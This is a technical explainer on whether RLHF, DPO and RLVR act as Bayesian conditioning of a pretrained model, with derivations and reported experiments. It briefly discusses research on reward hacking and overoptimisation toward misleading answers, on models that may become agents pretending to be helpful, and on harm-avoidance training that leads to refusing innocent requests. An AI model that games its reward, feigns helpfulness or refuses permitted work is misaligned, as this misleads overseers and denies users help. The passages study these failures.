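The delusion, measured as the KL divergence between the model's predictions about whether the lock would open and the correct probabilities, was 1.386 after training on the experts' games. It fell to 0.177 after further training on the model's own games, labelled with their real outcomes.

In this test, retraining made the model much more accurate about its situation but barely changed its success at opening the lock, which rose from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model trained from scratch on random play opened it only 0.05% of the time, so the experts' games had been very useful despite the delusion they caused. A model that flips each of the five unknown switches at most once can try no more than 6 of the 32 possible settings, or 19%, which may be why the success rates before and after retraining were both so low.

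The experiment on predictor-policy incoherence used noughts and crosses. A transformer with 2.7 million parameters learned from all 255,168 possible games and then played against an opponent that moved at random. Conditioned on winning, it played 10,000 games, trained on them, and repeated the process. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5. The last two columns give the incoherence, measured as the KL divergence between the model conditioned on winning and the same model without the condition.

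| Rounds of retraining | Score moving first | Score moving second | Incoherence moving first | Incoherence moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7125 | 0.6150 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| 1 | 0.8225 | 0.6775 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| 2 | 0.8325 | 0.6825 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The scores improved, mostly in the first round. They improved even when the model moved second, although it had always moved first in the games used for retraining. Incoherence didn't fall steadily, and it ended slightly higher than it began for the first player and slightly lower for the second. The theorem guarantees only that incoherence disappears in the limit, so these results don't contradict it, but they also give no direct evidence that the scores improved because the model became more coherent. Training on 10,000 games that contain many wins could improve play in other ways, for instance by giving the model more practice in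 the positions it reaches when it plays.

It is a long way from these games to language models. Douglas and colleagues name full-scale language models as the obvious next test, and suggest that self-delusion may contribute to hallucination and incoherence to the need for careful prompting. Neither suggestion has support from the experiments above. The models in both games also received an explicit label for success, while a language model with a prompt saying that the agent succeeds is conditioned only on somebody having written so. How far an ordinary prompt produces the over-cautious play of the card game is therefore unknown. Most deployed agents have also had reinforcement learning on their own outputs, which should reduce both problems if the theory is right. (Douglas and colleagues also mention that developers might keep the limitations on purpose, for safety.)

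The theorem is hard to apply to language models mainly because it assumes exact conditioning, while real retraining uses a limited number of runs. In a version of the card game with 20 rounds instead of three, random players draw 20 diamonds in a row about once in a million games. With exact conditioning, the chance of starting with diamonds would first drop to about 4 in a million, then double with each round of retraining and reach 1/2 after 19 rounds. But 10,000 sampled games would have only about a 1% chance of containing even one of these wins. Usually, all the wins in the sample would start with hearts, and training on them would make the best strategy even rarer.

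## Are RLHF and DPO also forms of conditioning?

RLHF and DPO condition the model in the sense that they share an objective whose exact solution is a Bayesian update, with the model before training as the prior and the reward as the evidence. But the proof describes the result of perfect training on single answers. Real training does not reach that result, and evidence on whether trained models resemble conditioned ones is mixed. For an agent in a partly random environment, the equivalence does not hold even in theory.

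### The exact solution

Take a single prompt. Let $y$ be an answer to it, $r(y)$ the reward for that answer, and $\pi_0(y)$ the probability that the model gave it before RLHF. The RLHF objective for a policy $\pi$ is then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the policy with the highest value of $J$ is

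$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

To see why, write $r(y)$ as $\beta \log \exp(r(y)/\beta)$ and combine the two sums:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y) \exp(r(y)/\beta)} = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions are equal. So $J$ is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$, and maximising $J$ means bringing the model as close as possible to $\pi^*$.

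Suppose a model has three possible answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. The solution depends on $\beta$ as follows.

| $\beta$ | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.671 | 0.212 | 0.117 |
| 1 | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 |
| 0.5 | 0.092 | 0.193 | 0.715 |
| 0.1 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 |

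At $\beta = 1$, the solution has an expected reward of 1.02 and a divergence of 0.34, so its value under the objective is 0.68. Leaving the model unchanged gives a value of 0.40. Always answering C gives the highest reward, 2, but has a divergence of $\ln 10$, about 2.30, so its value is −0.30.

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the model's probability concentrates on C. Korbak and colleagues argue that this is a flaw in plain reward maximisation, not a side effect of bad rewards or poor exploration. Even if C is the best answer, a model that can write only one text is undesirable. They cite earlier work on translation, summarisation and dialogue in which models lost fluency and variety. But with any $\beta$ above zero, every answer that had some probability before training keeps some afterwards, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states.

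### The reward as evidence

In terms of Bayes' rule, $\pi_0(y)$ is the prior and $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ is the likelihood. The likelihood of a single event can't exceed 1, so Korbak and colleagues assume that rewards are never positive. This assumption is mild, because we can subtract the highest possible reward from every reward without changing $\pi^*$.

In the example, the shifted rewards are −2, −1 and 0. At $\beta = 1$ they give likelihoods of 14%, 37% and 100%. Suppose a judge approves A, B and C with those probabilities. A program that samples answers from the original model and keeps only the ones the judge approves outputs A, B and C with probabilities 0.353, 0.274 and 0.373, the same as the RLHF solution. At $\beta = 0.5$, the likelihoods are squared, as if two independent judges both had to approve. At $\beta = 0.1$, ten judges would have to approve, so a smaller $\beta$ makes the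 same reward count as stronger evidence.

If the reward is 0 for answers that meet a condition and minus infinity for the rest, the likelihoods are 1 and 0, and the solution is ordinary conditioning for any $\beta$. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Answers with a curse get probability zero, and all others keep their relative odds. In practice an infinite penalty is unusable, because a model that gives a forbidden answer any probability above zero has an expected reward of minus infinity. If the reward is instead 1 for answers that meet the condition and 0 for the rest, the odds of meeting it are multiplied by $\exp(1/\beta)$. If the original model meets the condition 10% of the time, the solution meets it 23% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 94% at $\beta = 0.2$ and 99.96% at $\beta = 0.1$.

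Fine-tuning can therefore approximate any prompt. Suppose the model writes texts from scratch and gets a reward of $\lambda$ for each token that matches the prompt's token at the same position. Suppose also that the original model opens with the prompt once in a billion texts. With $\lambda = 30\beta$, each wrong token lowers a text's probability by a factor of about 10 trillion relative to texts with none, so the solution opens with the prompt at odds of at least 10,000 to 1. All texts that open with the prompt get the same reward, so their continuations keep their relative odds, as they do when a user supplies the prompt.

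The argument extends to any target distribution $q$ that gives no probability to texts the model could never produce. Setting $r(y) = \beta \log(q(y)/\pi_0(y))$ makes $q$ the solution. For instance, changing probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 at $\beta = 1$ requires rewards of −1.95, −0.69 and 2.08. This flexibility is useful for developers, but it makes the claim that RLHF conditions the model rather weak, because some set of rewards makes any trained model's behaviour an exact Bayesian update of the original. The claim has consequences only if we can state the condition and use it to predict what the model will do.

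The prior in this result is the model from just before RLHF, which is usually not a base model, since developers tend to do supervised fine-tuning first. Korbak treats each stage of training as taking the previous stage's posterior as its prior. Suppose two stages are each optimized exactly, with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ and penalties of strength $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ for moving away from the model each stage started with. If the first stage starts from $\pi_0$, the final distribution is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\exp(r_1(y)/\beta_1 + r_2(y)/\beta_2)$. Bayes' rule combines two independent pieces of evidence in the same way.

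### Deriving DPO

Nobody can calculate $\pi^*$ directly for a language model, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to train towards $\pi^*$ without calculating $Z$.

They first solve the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

They then assume that people choose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two rewards. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$,

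$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big)$$

Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same $Z$, and $\beta \log Z$ cancels when we substitute the first formula into the second. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can output. The DPO loss is the average negative log probability of the recorded choices, with the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$:

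$$L(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

In the three-answer example with $\beta = 1$, the log ratios for A, B and C at the solution are −0.68, 0.32 and 1.32. These are the original rewards minus $\log Z$, which is 0.68. Adjacent values still differ by 1, so the log ratios give the same preference probabilities as the rewards, with C beating B 73% of the time and beating A 88% of the time.

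At the start of training, $\pi$ equals $\pi_0$, so every log ratio is zero and the implied probability of either choice is 50%. The size of each update depends on the current implied probability of the wrong choice, which falls from 50% to 12% once the preferred answer leads by 2 points. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" tests DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO matched or beat RLHF on summaries and single-turn dialogue, and controlled the sentiment of generated text better.

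### When DPO and RLHF give different models

RLHF and DPO have the same solution if they use the same $\beta$ and starting model, the network can represent $\pi^*$, people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and RLHF's reward model learns the underlying rewards exactly. The comparisons also have to cover every answer the model might give, which real datasets never do. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function can be put in DPO's form by adding a constant for each prompt, which changes neither people's choices nor the best policy.

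Suppose people compare only A and B from the example, and B wins 73% of the time. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the ratio of B to A is 0.78. Probabilities of 0.51, 0.39 and 0.10 for A, B and C therefore give the same loss as 0.06, 0.04 and 0.90, although the second model almost always answers C, which nobody has judged. RLHF would penalise that shift directly, because its KL term covers all the answers the model gives. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO's constraint as only implicit, through the reference model. However, RLHF relies on the reward model's score for C, which is a guess if people never compared C with anything.

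DPO can also overfit a small dataset. If people compare two answers once and prefer the first, the DPO loss keeps falling as the probability of the second goes to zero, for any $\beta$. The model is thus trained as if people would always prefer the first answer. A reward model trained to perfection on one comparison would have the same problem, but developers can keep its scores moderate by limiting its training, and the KL penalty then limits how far those scores move the policy.

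The methods also differ in where their training answers come from. DPO learns from a fixed set, usually written by an earlier model, while RLHF uses the model's own latest answers, so training can correct mistakes the model has just begun to make. DPO's reference model may also not match the data. When the model that wrote the compared answers is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train a substitute on the preferred answers, which reduces the mismatch.

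The formula for $\pi^*$ does not guarantee that an RLHF training run gets near it. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) trained models of about 7 billion parameters in 100 runs with different settings. For RLHF, 37% of the runs diverged and only 15% raised the reward. Their alternative samples a batch of answers, fine-tunes the model on the best one using supervised learning with a KL penalty, and repeats. It raised the reward in 85% of its runs. These results come from one group using one implementation, and experienced teams may have done better.

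### From a theorem to a hypothesis

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) describe what they call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, which is that a network trained with RLHF is still a predictor of text and RLHF has only changed the condition under which it predicts. Alternatively, training may have turned the predictor into an agent that pursues high reward or some other goal of its own. Hubinger and colleagues consider the conditioning hypothesis plausible but uncertain. Korbak also separates this claim about models trained in practice from the mathematical result, which holds only in the limit.

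Whether a model is a predictor or an agent with its own goal affects how it behaves away from its training data. Developers can try to find a condition that leads a predictor to behave well, such as text by a careful and honest person. If the model is an agent with its own goal, changing the condition might change only how it pursues that goal.

Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways training could produce an agent. In the first, RLHF begins with a model that predicts a very helpful character. To predict this character, the model has to represent its background, habits and mistakes. Only the part that works out how to help is needed to earn reward, so training might gradually remove the rest.

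The second argument depends on which solution is simplest overall, regardless of the route training takes. A prompt supplies the condition, whereas after RLHF the weights have to store it. If the condition is complicated, a network might need less storage to hold a simple goal and work out what will earn reward. Hubinger and colleagues think the conditioning hypothesis is more likely to hold if the route matters, because training starts from a model that predicts text. A KL penalty or continued pretraining would also help, since the network would have to remain good at general prediction.

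Even if the hypothesis is true, it may be hard to tell which condition a reward has produced. A reward for helpfulness fits both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people for the probability that an answer has some yes-or-no property and using its logarithm as the reward. At $\beta = 1$, exact training would then at least condition the model on a known event. They also suggest limiting the range of the reward, which limits the size of the update. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, training can raise the probability of one answer relative to another by at most a factor of about 22,000.

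### Training that stops early

Many RLHF runs end long before the optimum, and some have no explicit KL penalty and stop when the divergence reaches a chosen level. Stopping early would not change the form of the result under an idealised training rule in which each step multiplies the probability of every answer $y$ by $\exp(\eta\, r(y))$ and rescales. After $k$ steps, the model is exactly $\pi^*$ with $\beta = 1/(k\eta)$. The repeated conditioning on success studied by Douglas and colleagues works this way for a single decision. The reward is the logarithm of the chance of success, and $k$ rounds correspond to $\beta = 1/k$.

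Ordinary gradient ascent follows a different path. Suppose each of the three answers has its own adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient for each score is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, 0.4. That gives −0.28 for A, 0.12 for B and 0.16 for C. A Bayesian update would multiply the odds of C over B and of B over A by the same factor, since both reward gaps are 1. The gradient step raises the log odds of B over A by 0.40 per unit of step size, but those of C over B by only 0.04, mainly because C is rare. A model stopped after this step doesn't match $\pi^*$ for these rewards at any value of $\beta$. Real networks share weights among answers, which complicates the path further.

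*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known experiment on this. Hubinger and colleagues report that, at the same divergence, an explicit KL penalty raised the reward model's score but not the true reward, and they infer that it may not matter much whether developers use a penalty or stop early. But they acknowledge that the penalised models learned a different policy, and that the hypothesis concerns how a model generalises, which reward curves don't measure.

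### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means that a model's score from the reward model keeps rising while the quality of its answers stalls or falls. It may look like evidence that RLHF isn't conditioning, but exact conditioning can produce it too. Suppose a model gives ordinary answers 79.9% of the time, good ones 20% of the time, and misleading ones 0.1% of the time. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and, mistakenly, 5. The exact solutions are:

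| $\beta$ | Ordinary | Good | Misleading | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.9% | 20.0% | 0.1% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 70.0% | 28.9% | 1.1% | 0.34 |
| 1 | 53.6% | 36.5% | 10.0% | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 6.1% | 90.6% | 4.59 |

The share of good answers rises and then collapses, while the average score only goes up. The inference is exact in every row, so the collapse comes from errors in the evidence, which here is the reward model's scores. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure: the target distribution may not capture what people want, or training may not reach the target. The first can cause overoptimisation on its own. In that case, the remedy is a better reward model or a larger $\beta$, which weakens the evidence and so reduces the damage when it is misleading.

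Mukobi and colleagues found this trade-off in practice. They measured reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving its answers, by how similar its outputs had become. A stronger KL penalty greatly reduced this similarity but lowered the reward somewhat.

Gao and colleagues found that larger policy models mostly started with a higher true reward rather than gaining more from training. The conditioning account would predict this if scale mainly improves the prior, but Hubinger and colleagues concede that other accounts might predict it too.

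The other finding, by Bai and colleagues in 2022, is that reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Korbak and colleagues list it as something the Bayesian view had yet to explain. A short calculation goes some way towards explaining it. If the rewards of the original model's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, then $\pi^*$ raises the average reward by $s^2/\beta$ at a divergence of $s^2/(2\beta^2)$, so

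$$\text{gain in reward} = s\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

Quadrupling the divergence therefore doubles the gain. The match is encouraging, but it is a match in the shape of the curve, and a model could follow the same trend without matching $\pi^*$ on each answer.

### Loss of diversity

A sharper test is to compare answers with equal rewards, since conditioning should preserve their relative odds. Models trained with reinforcement learning often undergo mode collapse instead, settling on one way of earning reward and neglecting others that are equally good. Hubinger and colleagues regard this as a systematic departure from the theoretical limit and a hint that there may be others. One of their examples is a model trained to avoid harm that also refuses innocent requests.

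They explain the collapse by the direction of the KL divergence. RLHF minimises it in a direction that lets a model drop one of the target's styles for a modest penalty. Pretraining minimises it in the other direction, where dropping a style makes the divergence infinite, so pretraining pushes a model to cover everything people write, even if it also produces some text that no person would write. Perfect training would reach the target in either direction, so the explanation applies only when training is imperfect. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) explains collapse in RLVR methods the same way, and notes that reversing the direction would require samples from the target distribution, which nobody can draw directly.

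*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the reward term itself causes mode collapse and the KL penalty only opposes it, so developers have to tune $\beta$ carefully. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) describes the tradeoff. Diversity keeps falling without a penalty, but adding one to preserve some of the model's original variety lowers its scores on training tasks and can prevent it from learning if the original model is weak.

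A fall in overall variety is not enough to refute conditioning, however. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, split a model's entropy, a standard measure of how varied its output is, into parts for correct and incorrect answers:

$$H(\pi) = h(\rho) + \rho\, H(\pi^+) + (1 - \rho)\, H(\pi^-)$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of correct answers, $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the distributions over correct and incorrect answers, and $h(\rho)$ is at most 0.69. In their experiments, incorrect answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones, because there are more ways to be wrong. If the entropies are 40 for incorrect answers and 10 for correct ones, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% lowers the total from about 34.5 to 16.5, even if the model's correct answers are as varied as before. The entropy of the correct answers alone is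 therefore the better test.

### RLVR with little or no KL penalty

RLVR is a simple case for this test because its rewards are only 0 and 1. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, $\pi^*$ approaches the original model conditioned on its answer being correct. But at $\beta = 0$ the objective no longer has a unique solution. A model that always gives the same correct proof has an expected reward of 1, and so does a model that alternates between 50 different correct proofs. Without a KL penalty, any resemblance to the conditioned model therefore has to come from the training dynamics.

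An ideal training path would preserve the relative odds of answers with the same reward. Huang and colleagues prove that the best small update to a policy multiplies the probabilities of all such answers by the same factor. If two correct methods start at 6% and 4%, they might rise to 54% and 36%, keeping their odds at 3 to 2.

Real updates use a limited number of sampled answers, and the resulting noise adds up. Suppose two correct methods are equally likely, and the model happens to sample one of them. The update might move the odds to 60:40 in favour of that method. Averaged over both possible samples, the probabilities haven't changed, but entropy drops from 0.693 to 0.673 whichever method is sampled. The next sample is drawn from the new odds, and over many steps the model tends to drift towards one method. Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls in this way when a model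 repeatedly trains on its own samples, under a condition on the shape of the entropy function. Entropy also fell as predicted when they gave every sample a reward of −1, even though this penalises common answers most often and so might be expected to increase variety.

To see the effect in RLVR, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems with GRPO and several kinds of penalty. A strong ordinary KL penalty preserved the variety of correct answers but severely limited the gain in accuracy. Without a penalty, accuracy was higher on problems similar to the training set, but performance collapsed on Apex 2025, a much harder set, after 20 passes through the data.

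Huang and colleagues then tried penalizing only divergence from the original distribution over correct answers. In each batch, they calculated how much the log probability of each correct answer had changed and subtracted the average change. They lowered the reward for correct answers that had gained more than the average and raised it for those that had gained less. They made no adjustment for incorrect answers, so the model could stop producing them without penalty. This method gave higher accuracy than an ordinary KL penalty that preserved about as much variety, and better results on the harder problems.

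A special penalty helps, which suggests that ordinary RLVR doesn't condition a model on being correct, at least in long runs. The experiments used one small model, so they don't show how far the largest systems drift. The experiments also weaken a 2022 argument by Korbak and colleagues that RLHF succeeds because it stays close to a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. Their evidence was that maximising reward without a KL term led to degenerate text, while methods that approach a target without reinforcement learning worked well. But maximising reward alone can also work well when answers can be checked, at least on problems like those in training.

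None of these tests directly compares a predictor with an agent. A network's outputs could become less varied even if it still works by predicting a character with fixed habits. The network could also match $\pi^*$ closely on the training prompts while pursuing a goal that affects its outputs only on other prompts. The results count against the hypothesis as an exact description of a model's probabilities, but they don't show how the model produces them.

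### What the equivalence assumes about the environment

The derivation treats a whole answer as one action, and Korbak and colleagues say their setting has no notion of state. That doesn't matter for a single answer, or for an agent in a sandbox where the same commands always produce the same output, because the model's tokens then determine the entire rollout. But a web search can return different pages on different days, and even in a long conversation the model doesn't control the user's replies.

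In these cases, the formula $\pi_0(\tau)\exp(r(\tau)/\beta)$ for a whole rollout $\tau$ would change the environment's probabilities along with the model's, which is the luck problem again. Training leaves the environment's factors as they were, so they cancel from the KL penalty, and the best policy at each step is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s, a)}{\beta}\right)$$

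where $Q(s, a)$ is the expected value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then continuing with the best policy, with future KL penalties included. This looks like the formula for single answers, but $Q$ averages over the environment's possible responses, as in Levine's correction, and depends on how the agent will act later. Korbak notes that reinforcement learning algorithms with this structure usually keep revising their estimate of $Q$, and with it the target for each action. They don't approach one fixed posterior, as the theory of RLHF assumes.

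Conditioning depends on the ratio between the chances of success, while KL-regularised reinforcement learning depends on the difference between them, so no single $\beta$ makes the two match in every situation an agent meets. Suppose two ways of fixing a bug are equally likely beforehand, and the first passes a flaky test 60% of the time and the second 50% of the time. Conditioning on a pass gives odds of 6 to 5 in favour of the first. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for passing gives odds of $\exp(0.1/\beta)$ to 1, which is about 22,000 to 1 at $\beta = 0.01$ and matches conditioning at a $\beta$ near 0.55. But if the chances of passing were 20% and 10%, conditioning would give odds of 2 to 1, while reinforcement learning with a $\beta$ near 0.55 would still give 6 to 5.

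## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring out existing ones?

In most published tests, RLVR makes a model much more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt, but the trained model solves few problems that the base model couldn't solve in a few hundred attempts. A better prompt or sampling method could in principle replace training that only selects among things the base model already does, but it couldn't replace training that adds abilities.

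A base model gives nearly every text some tiny probability, so correct proofs are among its possible outputs even before reinforcement learning. It is therefore more useful to ask how many attempts the model needs to produce a correct answer than whether it can produce one at all. Someone who can check answers can find a solution with probability 1 in 50 by sampling repeatedly, but not one with probability 1 in 10 billion.

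### Counting attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If it solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, then, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets out, the expected value over $N$ problems is

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ 1 - (1 - p_i)^k \right]$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average accuracy (pass@1) has risen from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

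*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in real models. It compares Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, prompted without worked examples, with versions trained by RLVR on mathematics, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts.

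In a more controlled experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested on 821 others. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Other problems, 1 attempt | Other problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
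| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Accuracy rose throughout training, while the number of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts slowly fell. Five other reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature to make its output as varied as the base model's recovered only a little of the loss.

Yue and colleagues also checked whether the trained models solved different problems from the base models. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 contest problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. They ran the same comparison on a sample of programming problems. The base model in this test had already been tuned to follow instructions. It solved 23 problems, and the trained version solved 20, including one that the base model had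 missed.

The claim that the trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model rests partly on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text's tokens are on average. On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the more likely of the base model's own answers. But an average can hide a few very unlikely tokens. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token answer each had probability 0.001 instead of 1, the answer's perplexity would rise by only about 7%, yet the whole answer would be $10^{30}$ times less likely.

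RLVR may not extend a model's abilities further because it depends on problems that the model already solves sometimes, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight attempts will contain a success less than 1% of the time.

Fine-tuning can get past this limit and add abilities when the data come from a better model. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained to imitate reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. It solved more problems than the base model, however many attempts the two were given.

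### Is the base model only guessing?

Given enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer by luck. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a test set with only 30 possible answers, on which a base model scored 100% after 8,192 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer to a given problem 64% of the time. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends using between 2 and 32 attempts.

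Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that the base model was guessing. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model gave at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems it had solved, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME, they removed the problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning, which left 18, and the pattern stayed much the same. It also appeared in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Guessing probably inflates mathematics scores when a model gets many attempts, but it doesn't explain the whole effect.

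*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result with far fewer attempts. It examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most probable token and got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random attempts. However, it solved them 23.5% of the time on average, so the test provides little evidence about harder problems.

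### Longer training and better-chosen problems

Another reply is that these experiments trained too briefly. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) cites ProRL, a 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues, for the view that prolonged reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve. The evidence on length alone is mixed. In the table above, more training steps meant fewer problems solved in 256 attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* attributes most of the gain from short training to formatting, but also describes a run that seemed to have levelled off at 30.0% accuracy and then reached 40.8% after 2,000 more steps. That gain is in average accuracy, so it could come from solving the same problems more reliably.

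The choice of training problems may matter more. *h1* (2025) joins short problems into chains, uses a curriculum that moves from short chains to longer ones, and rewards only the final answer. The model solves short chains often enough to earn rewards, and practicing on them helps it solve longer ones more often. According to *h1*, the model learned ways of reasoning that the base model didn't show even with a very large number of attempts.

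The base model doesn't always catch up when given more attempts. *INFUSER* (2026) introduces another training method and compares the trained model with Qwen3-8B-Base. On four mathematics benchmarks, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 128, but on a test of general reasoning, the base model caught up after only four. Yue and colleagues' results therefore describe common training recipes on fixed sets of problems and don't establish a general limit on reinforcement learning.

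### Sharpening the base model without training

If reinforcement learning only concentrates probability on what the base model already favours, a program could do this directly, with no training and no answer checker. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed sampling whole answers from the power distribution

$$\pi_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^\alpha}$$

where $p(x)$ is the base model's probability for the answer $x$, and $\alpha$ is 4 in their main experiments. This is also the exact solution of the RLHF objective when the reward is $\log p(x)$ and $\beta = 1/(\alpha - 1)$. The model's own confidence takes the place of a judge.

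If one answer is twice as likely as another, raising the probabilities to the fourth power makes it 16 times as likely, whether or not it is correct. Sharpening can therefore help only where the model tends to give correct answers higher probability than wrong ones.

Sampling from the power distribution differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's probabilities separately. Suppose an answer can begin with token A, which leads to one answer with probability 0.4, or token B, which leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. With $\alpha = 2$, low-temperature sampling gives A a weight of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and B a weight of $0.6^2 = 0.36$, so it picks A 31% of the time. Sampling from the power distribution gives A the same weight but B a weight of $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$, so it picks A 57% of the time. It favors a token that leads to one very likely answer over a token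 that leads to several less likely ones.

Nobody can calculate the sum in the formula for real answers, so Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings method, which needs only the ratio between two probabilities:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program replaces the old text $x$ with the new text $x'$ with probability

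$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(x')^\alpha\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\, q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

4. After ten such attempts, the model adds another block, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

Here $q(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ when the current text is $x$. Dividing by it corrects for the fact that the model proposes some rewrites more often than others.

Karan and Du compared this with GRPO training on mathematics problems. MATH500 tests mathematics, HumanEval tests programming, and GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The figures are the percentages of problems answered correctly in a single attempt.

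| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| | Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| | GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |

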